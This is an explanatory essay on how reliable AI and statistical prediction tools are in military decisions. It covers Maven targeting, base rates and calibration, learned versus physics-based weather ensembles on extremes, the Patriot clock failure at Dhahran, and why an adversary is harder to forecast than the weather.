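# The reliability of AI prediction tools in military decisions and how their uncertainty should be reported

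## What do military prediction tools do, and what would make one reliable?

Military prediction tools are computer programs that help officers judge what is happening, what will happen next and what effects their own actions would have. Armed forces built such tools long before modern AI, from weather models to simulations of whole campaigns. Most are decision-support systems, which give a person analyses, forecasts or recommendations but leave the decision to that person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes missile guidance and drone swarm control from this class because nobody reads their output and then makes a choice.

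Some military decision support systems are very simple. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often cannot trace how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are wary of the word "support" because some of these systems appear to weaken the human role in a decision.

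### Estimates, forecasts and projections

People use "prediction" for at least three different outputs. An estimate is a statement about what is true now, such as "The enemy brigade has about forty tanks in that wood." A forecast is about a future event or quantity and, if made properly, includes a probability or a range, such as "There is a 70% chance that the brigade crosses the river within a week." A projection is about what would happen if one's own side took a given action, such as "If we destroy the bridge, the crossing will be delayed by ten days."

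They differ in how easily staff can check them. Staff can check the tank count the same afternoon with a drone. They have to wait a week to check the forecast, and even then a single crossing barely tests the "70%"; that takes a long run of such forecasts. The projection is the hardest to check, because if the commander leaves the bridge standing, nobody learns whether the ten days were right, and if the commander destroys it, nobody learns when the brigade would have crossed otherwise. A projection usually also includes a forecast, in this case of how fast the enemy's engineers will respond. Projections that rest on physics, such as how far a jet will get on its remaining fuel, are much easier to trust.

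Product brochures don't keep these categories separate. Probasco and colleagues sorted the tasks that governments and companies have proposed into awareness, planning and prediction, and found that many products span more than one. Their prediction category also mixes estimates with forecasts, since it includes both early warning of preparations for war and the odds that a plan will succeed. A warning of preparations is an estimate because it concerns whether an enemy is preparing for war today. It becomes a forecast only when someone infers from the preparations that an attack will follow.

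### What the tools of 2026 are known to do

The best-documented system now in use is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 that first used AI to find targets in drone video. US forces relied on the system in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference that the total reached 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official there said the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, as Harper (2026)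 reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System. Its communications agency, NCIA, bought the system on 25 March 2025 for intelligence fusion, targeting, awareness and planning (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Its director told SIGNAL Media that more than 10,000 people use it (*NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*), and all 32 member states have access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

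Most of what these systems demonstrably do is estimation. Maven merges many streams of data (179 of them at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS) onto one map, and image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each likely target. Maven also makes small physical projections. Once a user picks a target, it compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, do more open-ended work. They draft summaries and possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. In the Iran campaign, Central Command used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, to generate and rank roughly the first 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A ranking of targets is a recommendation and does not predict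 what the enemy will do next.

There are fewer documented examples of forecasting. A former Maven technology chief has said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, which is close to forecasting, but CSIS's account of the remark mentions no probabilities or record of accuracy. NATO used its system in a 2026 exercise to automate the responses of a simulated enemy, but an exercise cannot show whether a real enemy would respond the same way. In Harper's report, Stanley said the Pentagon is good at "tactical use cases" but not yet good at combining its supply data to work out what a fight of 90 or 180 days would need.

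Two episodes from the Iran war show why it helps to ask which kind of output a tool produces. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts exceed 170. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The building had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports summarised by Al-Monitor (2026). If so, the strike relied on a failed estimate, a statement about the present that was true only in the past. The second episode is the war itself, which has lasted nine months without the victory its planners expected. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more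 and faster strikes lead to strategic success. That question calls for a projection, and by Feldstein's account leaders answered it themselves by treating speed and scale as victory.

Vendors claim much more. The defence contractor Leidos has advertised a system that "provides accurate, global forecasts" of instability up to five years ahead, based on millions of pieces of public data. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has said it will let commanders wargame different strategies, which amounts to projecting outcomes on demand. Probasco and colleagues, who collected these statements, say they lack exact information about how the products work. None of the statements includes an error rate. Some of these systems may forecast well, but an advertisement is not evidence that they do. That would take validation, which is evidence that a model represents the real world well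 enough for a stated use. According to research that Probasco and colleagues cite, few combat models other than physics-based ones have ever been sufficiently validated.

Most of the available figures for Maven measure speed and labour. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is an impressive gain in productivity, but it doesn't show how often Maven identified objects correctly. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

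### Why "90% accurate" says little

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that warns of attacks on a base and advertises it as 90% accurate. In tests, the tool raised the alarm before 90% of attacks and stayed silent on 90% of quiet days.

It depends almost entirely on the base rate, which is how often an event happens in comparable cases, before anyone considers anything particular to this case. Say that attacks come on 1% of days. Over 10,000 days there are then 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet days. The tool catches 90 of the attacks. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the quiet days, which makes 990. Of its 1,080 alarms, 90 are true:

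90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3%

So eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though every figure in the brochure was correct. A device that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be more accurate than the product because it would be right on 99% of days.

An alarm still raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 8%, and silence lowers it to about 0.1%. An 8% risk may well justify doubling the guard, but hardly a pre-emptive strike. For half of the alarms to be true, the tool would have to stay silent on about 99.1% of days without an attack, instead of 90%. The share of true alarms also rises when attacks are more common. On a front where attacks come on 20% of days, 69% of alarms would be true with the same error rates.

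A figure like "90%" can also mean two different things. Probasco and colleagues suggest that instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a screen could show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. That figure is the share of alarms that came true, whereas the 90% in the brochure is the share of attacks that the tool caught. The two shares differ by a factor of eleven in the example above, and a buyer who hears only "90%" cannot tell which one it refers to.

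### Calibration and sharpness

A tool that gives a probability is better than an alarm that only signals yes or no. The natural test of such a tool is calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, events that it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration is necessary but surprisingly easy to achieve. If the enemy attacks a supply road on 20 days out of 100, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of attack every morning is perfectly calibrated, because attacks follow on 20% of those mornings. That forecast can help someone decide how many spare trucks to buy for the year, but it can't help an officer pick a day for the convoy, because the forecast is the same every day. It lacks sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive a set of forecasts is, whether or not they are right.

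The last clause of that definition matters because anyone can make confident forecasts. A second forecaster might declare an attack certain on 20 days and impossible on the other 80, while picking the days no better than chance. Those forecasts are as sharp as possible, but they are worse than no forecast at all. A third might state 80% on 20 days and 5% on the rest, and attacks might occur at those rates.

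The Brier score puts all of them on one scale. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an event coded as 1 and a non-event as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% followed by an attack costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The same forecast followed by a quiet day costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Averaged over the 100 days, the three forecasters come out like this:

| Forecaster | Stated chance of attack | Attacks that followed | Calibrated? | Brier score |
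|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 20% on all 100 days | 20 of 100 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Certain, but guessing | 100% on 20 days; 0% on 80 days | 4 of 20; 16 of 80 | No | 0.32 |
| Informed | 80% on 20 days; 5% on 80 days | 16 of 20; 4 of 80 | Yes | 0.07 |

Only the informed forecaster is both calibrated and sharp, and only those forecasts would help the officer with the convoy. A reliable tool needs both properties. (Forecasts that come as ranges, such as the tonnes of fuel a division will burn, need scores of their own.)

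A Brier score means little without the base rate, because even a forecaster with no skill can score well when events are rare. In the alarm tool example, attacks come on 1% of days, so someone who forecasts 1% every day scores 0.0099 (lower is better). If officers read each alarm as certainty and each silence as safety, the tool scores 0.10, about ten times worse. With the same sensors and software, showing a probability of 8.3% on alarm days and 0.1% on other days would lower the score to about 0.0092, slightly better than forecasting the base rate every day.

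### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a change of scene

There is a limit to how sharp a forecaster can become while staying calibrated, which Probasco and colleagues explain with a fair coin. Enough tosses will make anyone nearly certain that heads comes up half the time, but they won't help predict the next toss. The uncertainty that remains is irreducible, meaning that more data of the available kind would not remove it. In a war, for example, another thousand satellite images may reveal nothing more about where an enemy general will attack, though one intercepted order might settle it. Often there will be no such order to intercept, or the general may not have decided yet. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that looks forward to AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", and they answer that nobody can do this in most real settings.

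Model uncertainty, by contrast, comes from limited data or a wrong model, and people could in principle reduce it. Someone who has seen an unfamiliar coin land heads three times in a row does not know whether it is fair, but could find out with a few hundred more tosses. A logistics officer with failure records for only five engines of a new type is in the same position. A buyer can reduce model uncertainty by paying for more testing, but more data of the same kind will not reduce the other sort of uncertainty.

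Both ideas depend on the assumption that future cases will resemble those in the records. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different from above. They also cite models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators cannot always see such a failure happening, which is one reason the criteria from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, begin with the scope of a tool's intended use.

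A shift can make the displayed risk wrong even when the tool detects attacks as well as before. Suppose engineers tuned the base's alarm in peacetime, so that the screen correctly shows an 8% risk of attack on alarm days and 0.1% on other days. Then war breaks out, which is the situation the base bought the system for, and attacks come on 20% of days. The tool still catches 90% of attacks and still clears 90% of quiet days. But attacks now come on 69% of alarm days and nearly 3% of other days, while the screen still shows 8% and 0.1%. The displayed risk is too low by a factor of about eight on alarm days and more than twenty on other days.

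## How reliable are forecasts grounded in physical laws?

Armed forces need weather forecasts to decide when aircraft can fly, ships can sail and parachutists can jump. Meteorologists score these forecasts against measurements every day, so users can judge their accuracy without relying on vendors' claims. Probasco and colleagues describe near-term weather forecasts as highly accurate but put the limit of reliable prediction at only about a week, even though people have long observed the weather, measure it well and understand its laws reasonably well.

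### How a physics-based forecast becomes a probability

A physics-based weather forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Weather centres collect measurements from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, and blend them with their own latest short-range forecast, which fills the gaps between instruments. The result, called an analysis, gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid. A computer then uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each value will change over the next few minutes. It updates the grid and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses rough formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a grid cell.

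Every analysis contains small errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, those errors multiply. Suppose they double every two days. An error of 0.1°C then grows to 0.2°C after two days and 3.2°C after ten. If better instruments cut the initial error in half, the forecast is 3.2°C off on day twelve instead of day ten, so doubling the precision buys only two extra days. (The doubling time is just an illustration. Real errors also level off eventually, because two days in the same season can only differ so much.)

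Forecast errors grow faster on some days than on others, and a single forecast doesn't show which days those are. Meteorologists therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from varied starting conditions or models, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. Ensembles have been an integral part of forecasting for three decades, according to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a paper on a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble, the usual benchmark for others, has about 50 members, each with a slightly different starting state. If the wind exceeds the limit for a parachute drop in 15 of 50 members, the forecast probability of exceeding that limit is 30%. The members stay close together in settled weather, which makes the forecast sharp, and spread apart when a storm is forming.

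### Checking the spread against the error

Forecasters can trust that 30% only if the members differ from each other about as much as the forecast tends to miss. They check this by comparing the standard deviation of the members (the spread) with the error of the members' average. In a reliable ensemble the two match over many forecasts, though not in each one. The ensemble understates the uncertainty if the ratio of spread to error is below 1, because its members differ too little, and overstates it if the ratio is above 1.

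Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its typical error, using temperature forecasts over land in 2022. The ratio of spread to error was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 at five days. At 0.65, an ensemble with a spread of 1°C has a typical error of about 1.5°C. The outcome was also hotter than every member far more often than it was colder than every member, so an officer who read "0 of 50 members" as "impossible" would have been repeatedly surprised by heat.

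This fault is well known, and weather centres routinely correct raw output with statistics from past forecasts. Wessel and colleagues applied one standard correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and it brought spread and error close to balance. So a model with sound physics can still give poor probabilities, and a good archive of its past misses can repair most of the damage. (ECMWF has refined the ensemble's grid since 2022, so the uncorrected figures may have improved too.)

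### Models that learn the weather from records

Learned weather models infer how the atmosphere behaves from decades of records, rather than solving the equations that govern it. Most of these records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. During training, the computer gives a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, compares its output with the state six hours later, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. To make a forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

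These models depend on physics more than they appear to. Physics-based software helped produce the records they learn from, and in current operational systems it also supplies the analysis that each forecast starts from.

Developers trained the first successful learned models to produce a single forecast and minimise its squared error, which rewards predicting the average of all possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a base, the average is a weak storm over the base, where no storm will pass. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this smoothing also shrinks the differences between ensemble members, so the resulting probabilities do not match reality.

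Google DeepMind's GenCast solved much of this problem. At each step, it gradually refines random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours later. Repeating the process with different noise produces an ensemble of forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported that the model produced 15-day forecasts in 8 minutes and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, under the name FGN.

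Public weather services have since put learned ensembles into daily operation. ECMWF launched its own, AIFS ENS, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and runs it alongside its physics-based system. The model adds noise inside its network, and its training score rewards realistic variety as well as accuracy. Each member needs only one pass through the network per step, so AIFS ENS needs much less computation than a model like GenCast. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the second version replaced the first on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts four times a day, reaching 15 days ahead on a grid of about 31 km, and anyone can download them for free.

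Lang and Magnusson compared the first version with the physics-based ensemble over a year. The first version was up to 25% better for conditions higher in the atmosphere and better for temperature near the ground, but worse for wind 10 metres above the ground. Its spread was larger than its error for a range of variables higher in the atmosphere, the opposite of the fault that Wessel and colleagues found in the physics-based ensemble. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because AIFS ENS takes its varied starting states from the physics-based ensemble. Engineers had sized those variations for a model with larger errors.

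The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a learned ensemble of 31 members. It has comparable skill to NOAA's physics-based ensemble and needs only 9% of the computing resources, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports a better early result, with forecasts staying skilful 18 to 24 hours further ahead. NOAA also combines the learned and physics-based members in a hybrid ensemble, which consistently beat both ensembles in initial tests. This may be because the two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes.

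It is unclear whether any military weather service bases its operational forecasts on a learned model. *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future* (Albon, 2025) reported that the US Air Force organisation that supplies weather tools to the military and the intelligence agencies expected to finish moving to cloud computing in 2026, but it is unclear whether that organisation uses a learned model for its forecasts. Access is not an obstacle, because ECMWF provides its forecasts for free.

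### Weather that breaks the records

A model trained on past weather might fail when conditions are more extreme than any in its training data, whereas the equations of physics still apply. This matters to armies because extreme weather can ruin an operation planned for normal conditions.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models that give single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They identified the cases in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a grid point beat its record for that calendar month, going back to 1979. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The learned models were mostly more accurate on ordinary weather, but the physics-based forecast was more accurate on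 the records at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record fell, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling.

In October 2026 papers, Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*) dispute what this means. Both groups point out that the three learned models predict an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C, and the record is 39°C. The correct average is 38°C. If someone later checks only the days that reached 40°C, the forecast will be 2°C too low every time, although there was nothing wrong with it. A fairer test is whether the model gave a one-in-three chance of breaking the record, which a forecast of a single temperature cannot show.

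Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. But this second test still compared an average with one physically realistic scenario. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical adjustment to all the models' forecasts before comparing them. The learned models, GraphCast and FuXi in particular, were then more informative about extremes in most settings.

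Ensembles allow a more direct test. Wessel and colleagues compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022, at lead times of up to five days:

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, against raw physics (3 days ahead) | Observed records divided by forecast records (3 days ahead) | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
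| Physics, corrected | 14% better | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The third column measures calibration. Records happened 48% more often than the raw physics-based ensemble predicted, while the learned ensembles predicted close to the right frequency. The usual statistical correction forecast too many records.

These good results for the learned models depend on which data are taken as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their lead and sometimes fell behind. Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles again came out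 ahead. But 50 to 52% of the station records were hotter than every learned member, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based forecasts. This is presumably partly because a grid cell almost 30 km wide cannot reproduce the temperature at one spot. Still, a commander concerned with a single airfield would have had no warning of about half the record highs, even from the best ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the records, with four learned ensembles and lead times of up to ten days. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62% better at a much higher threshold (two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes above the record). These scores don't quite settle the worry about extrapolation. Only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, and some of them may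 belong to the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Its overall lead came from the days without extreme heat, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are a real benefit, but they give a planner little evidence about whether the model will predict a disaster that does occur. The evidence is stronger for extreme cold, where all four learned ensembles also did better on the extremes that occurred.

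The learned ensembles were weakest on wind. Two days ahead, a smaller version of GenCast scored 29% worse than the physics-based forecast on record-breaking winds. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast winds far beyond the record about five times as often as they occurred. One of the four learned ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen, beat the physics-based forecast on record-breaking winds throughout.

With tropical cyclones, similarly, a fleet that relied on a learned model instead of a physics-based one could get a better forecast of a storm's path but a worse forecast of its winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025 and found that, for about 90% of them, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's true positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak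 winds early in the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, and the learned models' storms still resembled those in ERA5 after further training on better data.

A model that performs well on average can also do poorly on unusual storm paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but worse for rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast, so newer ensembles may well do better.

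None of this shows how a learned model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. The cleanest way to find out is to remove the extreme events from the data, retrain the model and test whether it can forecast one. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments and cite work by Sun and colleagues as an example. Chalumeau and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Sun's team among the studies that exposed serious shortcomings, though they add that much of the earlier evidence comes from single-forecast models. However, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to forecast weather that is new to one region if it has seen similar weather in others.

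For temperature, learned ensembles have been at least as reliable as the physics-based models they imitate, and in most tests more reliable. It is still unclear whether this holds for strong wind, and wind is what pilots, gunners and parachutists worry about most.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A forecast can also fail when its physics is undisputed. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery stationed there to stop such missiles never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by what is now the US Government Accountability Office, traces the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

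The Patriot is a weapon, not a decision-support system, but it has to forecast a missile's path to hit it. Once its radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer calculates where the missile should appear next and searches only that region of the sky, called the range gate. The forecast uses little more than the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. Over such a short interval, this kind of prediction is among the most reliable. Probasco and colleagues cite the calculation of impact points from ballistic trajectories as a prediction that deserves trust.

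The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. In Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a computer scientist's account from July 1992, the stored number is 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was

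360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO lists how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last shift would be about 575 metres.)

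Skeel noticed that the rounding error should have cancelled almost completely, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time of day. If the pulses are one second apart and the computer converts both times in the same way, both are 0.34 seconds slow, and the interval between them is wrong by only about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres. But when programmers modified the old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. This incomplete change did more harm than the original rounding, because the computer subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, calculated an interval of 1.34 seconds instead of one, and looked for the missile more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

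The Patriot's error grew linearly with running time, unlike errors in a weather forecast, so anyone with the data could have calculated when it would become dangerous. On 11 February, two weeks before the strike, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which at that rate takes 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, and they assumed that other crews did not run their systems continuously for 8 hours or more. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the fatal strike.

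The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to run for only a few hours before it moved. In Saudi Arabia it stood in one place for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound, so any validation for its original use did not carry over. US commanders had portable recorders that could have captured the system's performance, but did not use them for fear of causing a shutdown. The drift came to light because Israeli commanders did use recorders. An accurate clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

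### What makes these forecasts dependable

ECMWF faced a milder version of the same problem in 2026, when it prepared an upgrade to the physics-based system that supplies the starting state for its learned models. The upgrade produced different starting states for the same weather, which is a form of distribution shift. In tests with the new starting states, the first version of the learned system had errors up to 20% larger in near-surface temperature, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. The engineers retrained the model on samples of the new data, and by the time they released both upgrades together, only a small loss of accuracy in Arctic temperatures remained.

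The engineers could catch the fault early because weather forecasting has four advantages. The dynamics are stable, since air obeys the same laws every day and doesn't react to the forecast, as an enemy might. Instruments measure the forecast quantities directly, at thousands of places. Trials are plentiful, with four global runs a day, or 1,460 a year. And the scores arrive within days, soon enough to act on. The Patriot also had stable dynamics and direct measurements, but it had few trials against Scuds, and the US crews weren't recording them.

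Even in weather forecasting, these advantages shrink for extreme events. A year of forecasts contains thousands of ordinary windy days but, in the test by Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 cases of the most extreme heat. A commander therefore has much more reason to trust a 30% chance of strong wind on Thursday than a 1% chance of the worst storm on record, even if both come from the same ensemble.

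## Why is an adversary harder to predict than the weather?

Weather forecasters work from stable physical laws and direct measurements, and they make many forecasts and soon learn whether each was right. Someone forecasting an enemy's next move usually has none of these advantages. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend extra scrutiny for any tool that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and on data that apply directly to the case. CSET explains in its 2025 report on the same subject that, for predictions about human interactions, "we lack accurate models and directly observed data."

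An adversary is harder to predict than the weather because it hides its intentions, comparable cases are few, some of the evidence may be fake, its habits change, and it may react to the forecast itself. Better technology helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

### Hidden intentions and few past cases

A barometer measures air pressure, one of the quantities in the equations that govern the weather, but no instrument measures what a general intends. Probasco and colleagues point out that people's thoughts show only indirectly, in what they do and say. An analyst who sees fuel trucks near a river can only infer that somebody means to cross it, and the trucks could also be there for an exercise, for a withdrawal, or to keep the general's options open.

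Engineers who lack data can sometimes simulate it. This works for missiles, tanks, planes and ships because engineers understand the mechanics and can test the simulation against the real thing. Nobody can test a simulated general staff in the same way, and running more simulated battles adds no knowledge about enemy commanders beyond what the programmers put in.

A large number of past cases could make up for weak theory, but Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of uprisings on record, compared with orders of magnitude more weather events. Suppose analysts find ten past cases with the same warning signs they see today, and unrest followed in seven of them. The natural forecast is a 70% chance of unrest, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 700 out of 1,000 cases, it would run from 67% to 73%. Even the wider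 interval is too narrow if the ten cases come from different countries and decades, because what happened in one society may not be a guide to another.

Adversaries try to conceal their most valuable capabilities, so data are often scarcest where a commander needs them most. Probasco and colleagues conclude that without enough observations, AI tools are less useful than traditional intelligence analysis, in which people draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. The advantage of traditional analysis is less clear than it was in 2024, because language models can now take in a lot of context too.

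### Deception and changing habits

Storms don't send up fake clouds. An enemy can, in effect, and can make good evidence worthless without hiding anything. Say an army brings bridging equipment to a river before 90% of its real crossings, and on 10% of comparable occasions when it has no plan to cross. If a crossing was a 50–50 matter beforehand, the sight of the equipment raises its probability to

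0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Then the army finds out what the defenders watch for, and starts bringing the equipment on 60% of the occasions when it has no plan to cross. The same sight now gives a probability of only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If the army did this on 90% of those occasions, the equipment would carry no information and the probability would stay at 50%. Software trained on the old records would still give a probability of 90%, even though every sensor had worked perfectly.

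Enemies can also distort the data a tool learns from. Some avoid surveillance better than others, so the data over-represent the careless ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect adversaries to go further and poison the data and training of military AI systems. They warn that predictions from poisoned data are "useless or worse". Such a prediction can be worse than none because a commander without a forecast knows to keep a reserve.

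An adversary's habits also change for reasons other than deception. A new general may prefer night attacks, an army short of trucks may switch to rail, and troops who have lost a column to drones may stop driving in columns. Weather records from 1985 are still useful because the air obeys the same physical laws, but an army has changed too much since then for its old records to be as reliable a guide. Forecasters therefore have to choose between a few relevant recent cases and a larger number of outdated ones.

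### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change how people act and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this argument and surveys the branch of machine learning that now studies "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict.

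A forecast can change what people do, which can make it come true or make it fail. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, whom an oracle told that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians. The prophecy led him to attack, and he destroyed his own empire. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves fail, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app shows as clear. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this can happen without deliberate manipulation, since the drivers only want to get home. Similarly, if software rates one supply road as the safest and all of an army's convoys take it, that road could become the best place for an ambush.

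A prediction can change the outcome it predicts only if someone learns of it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in saying that performativity occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had already distinguished private predictions from public ones in 1954. Military forecasts are usually secret, but an enemy can still respond to them by watching what the defender does, such as posting guards, laying mines or rerouting convoys.

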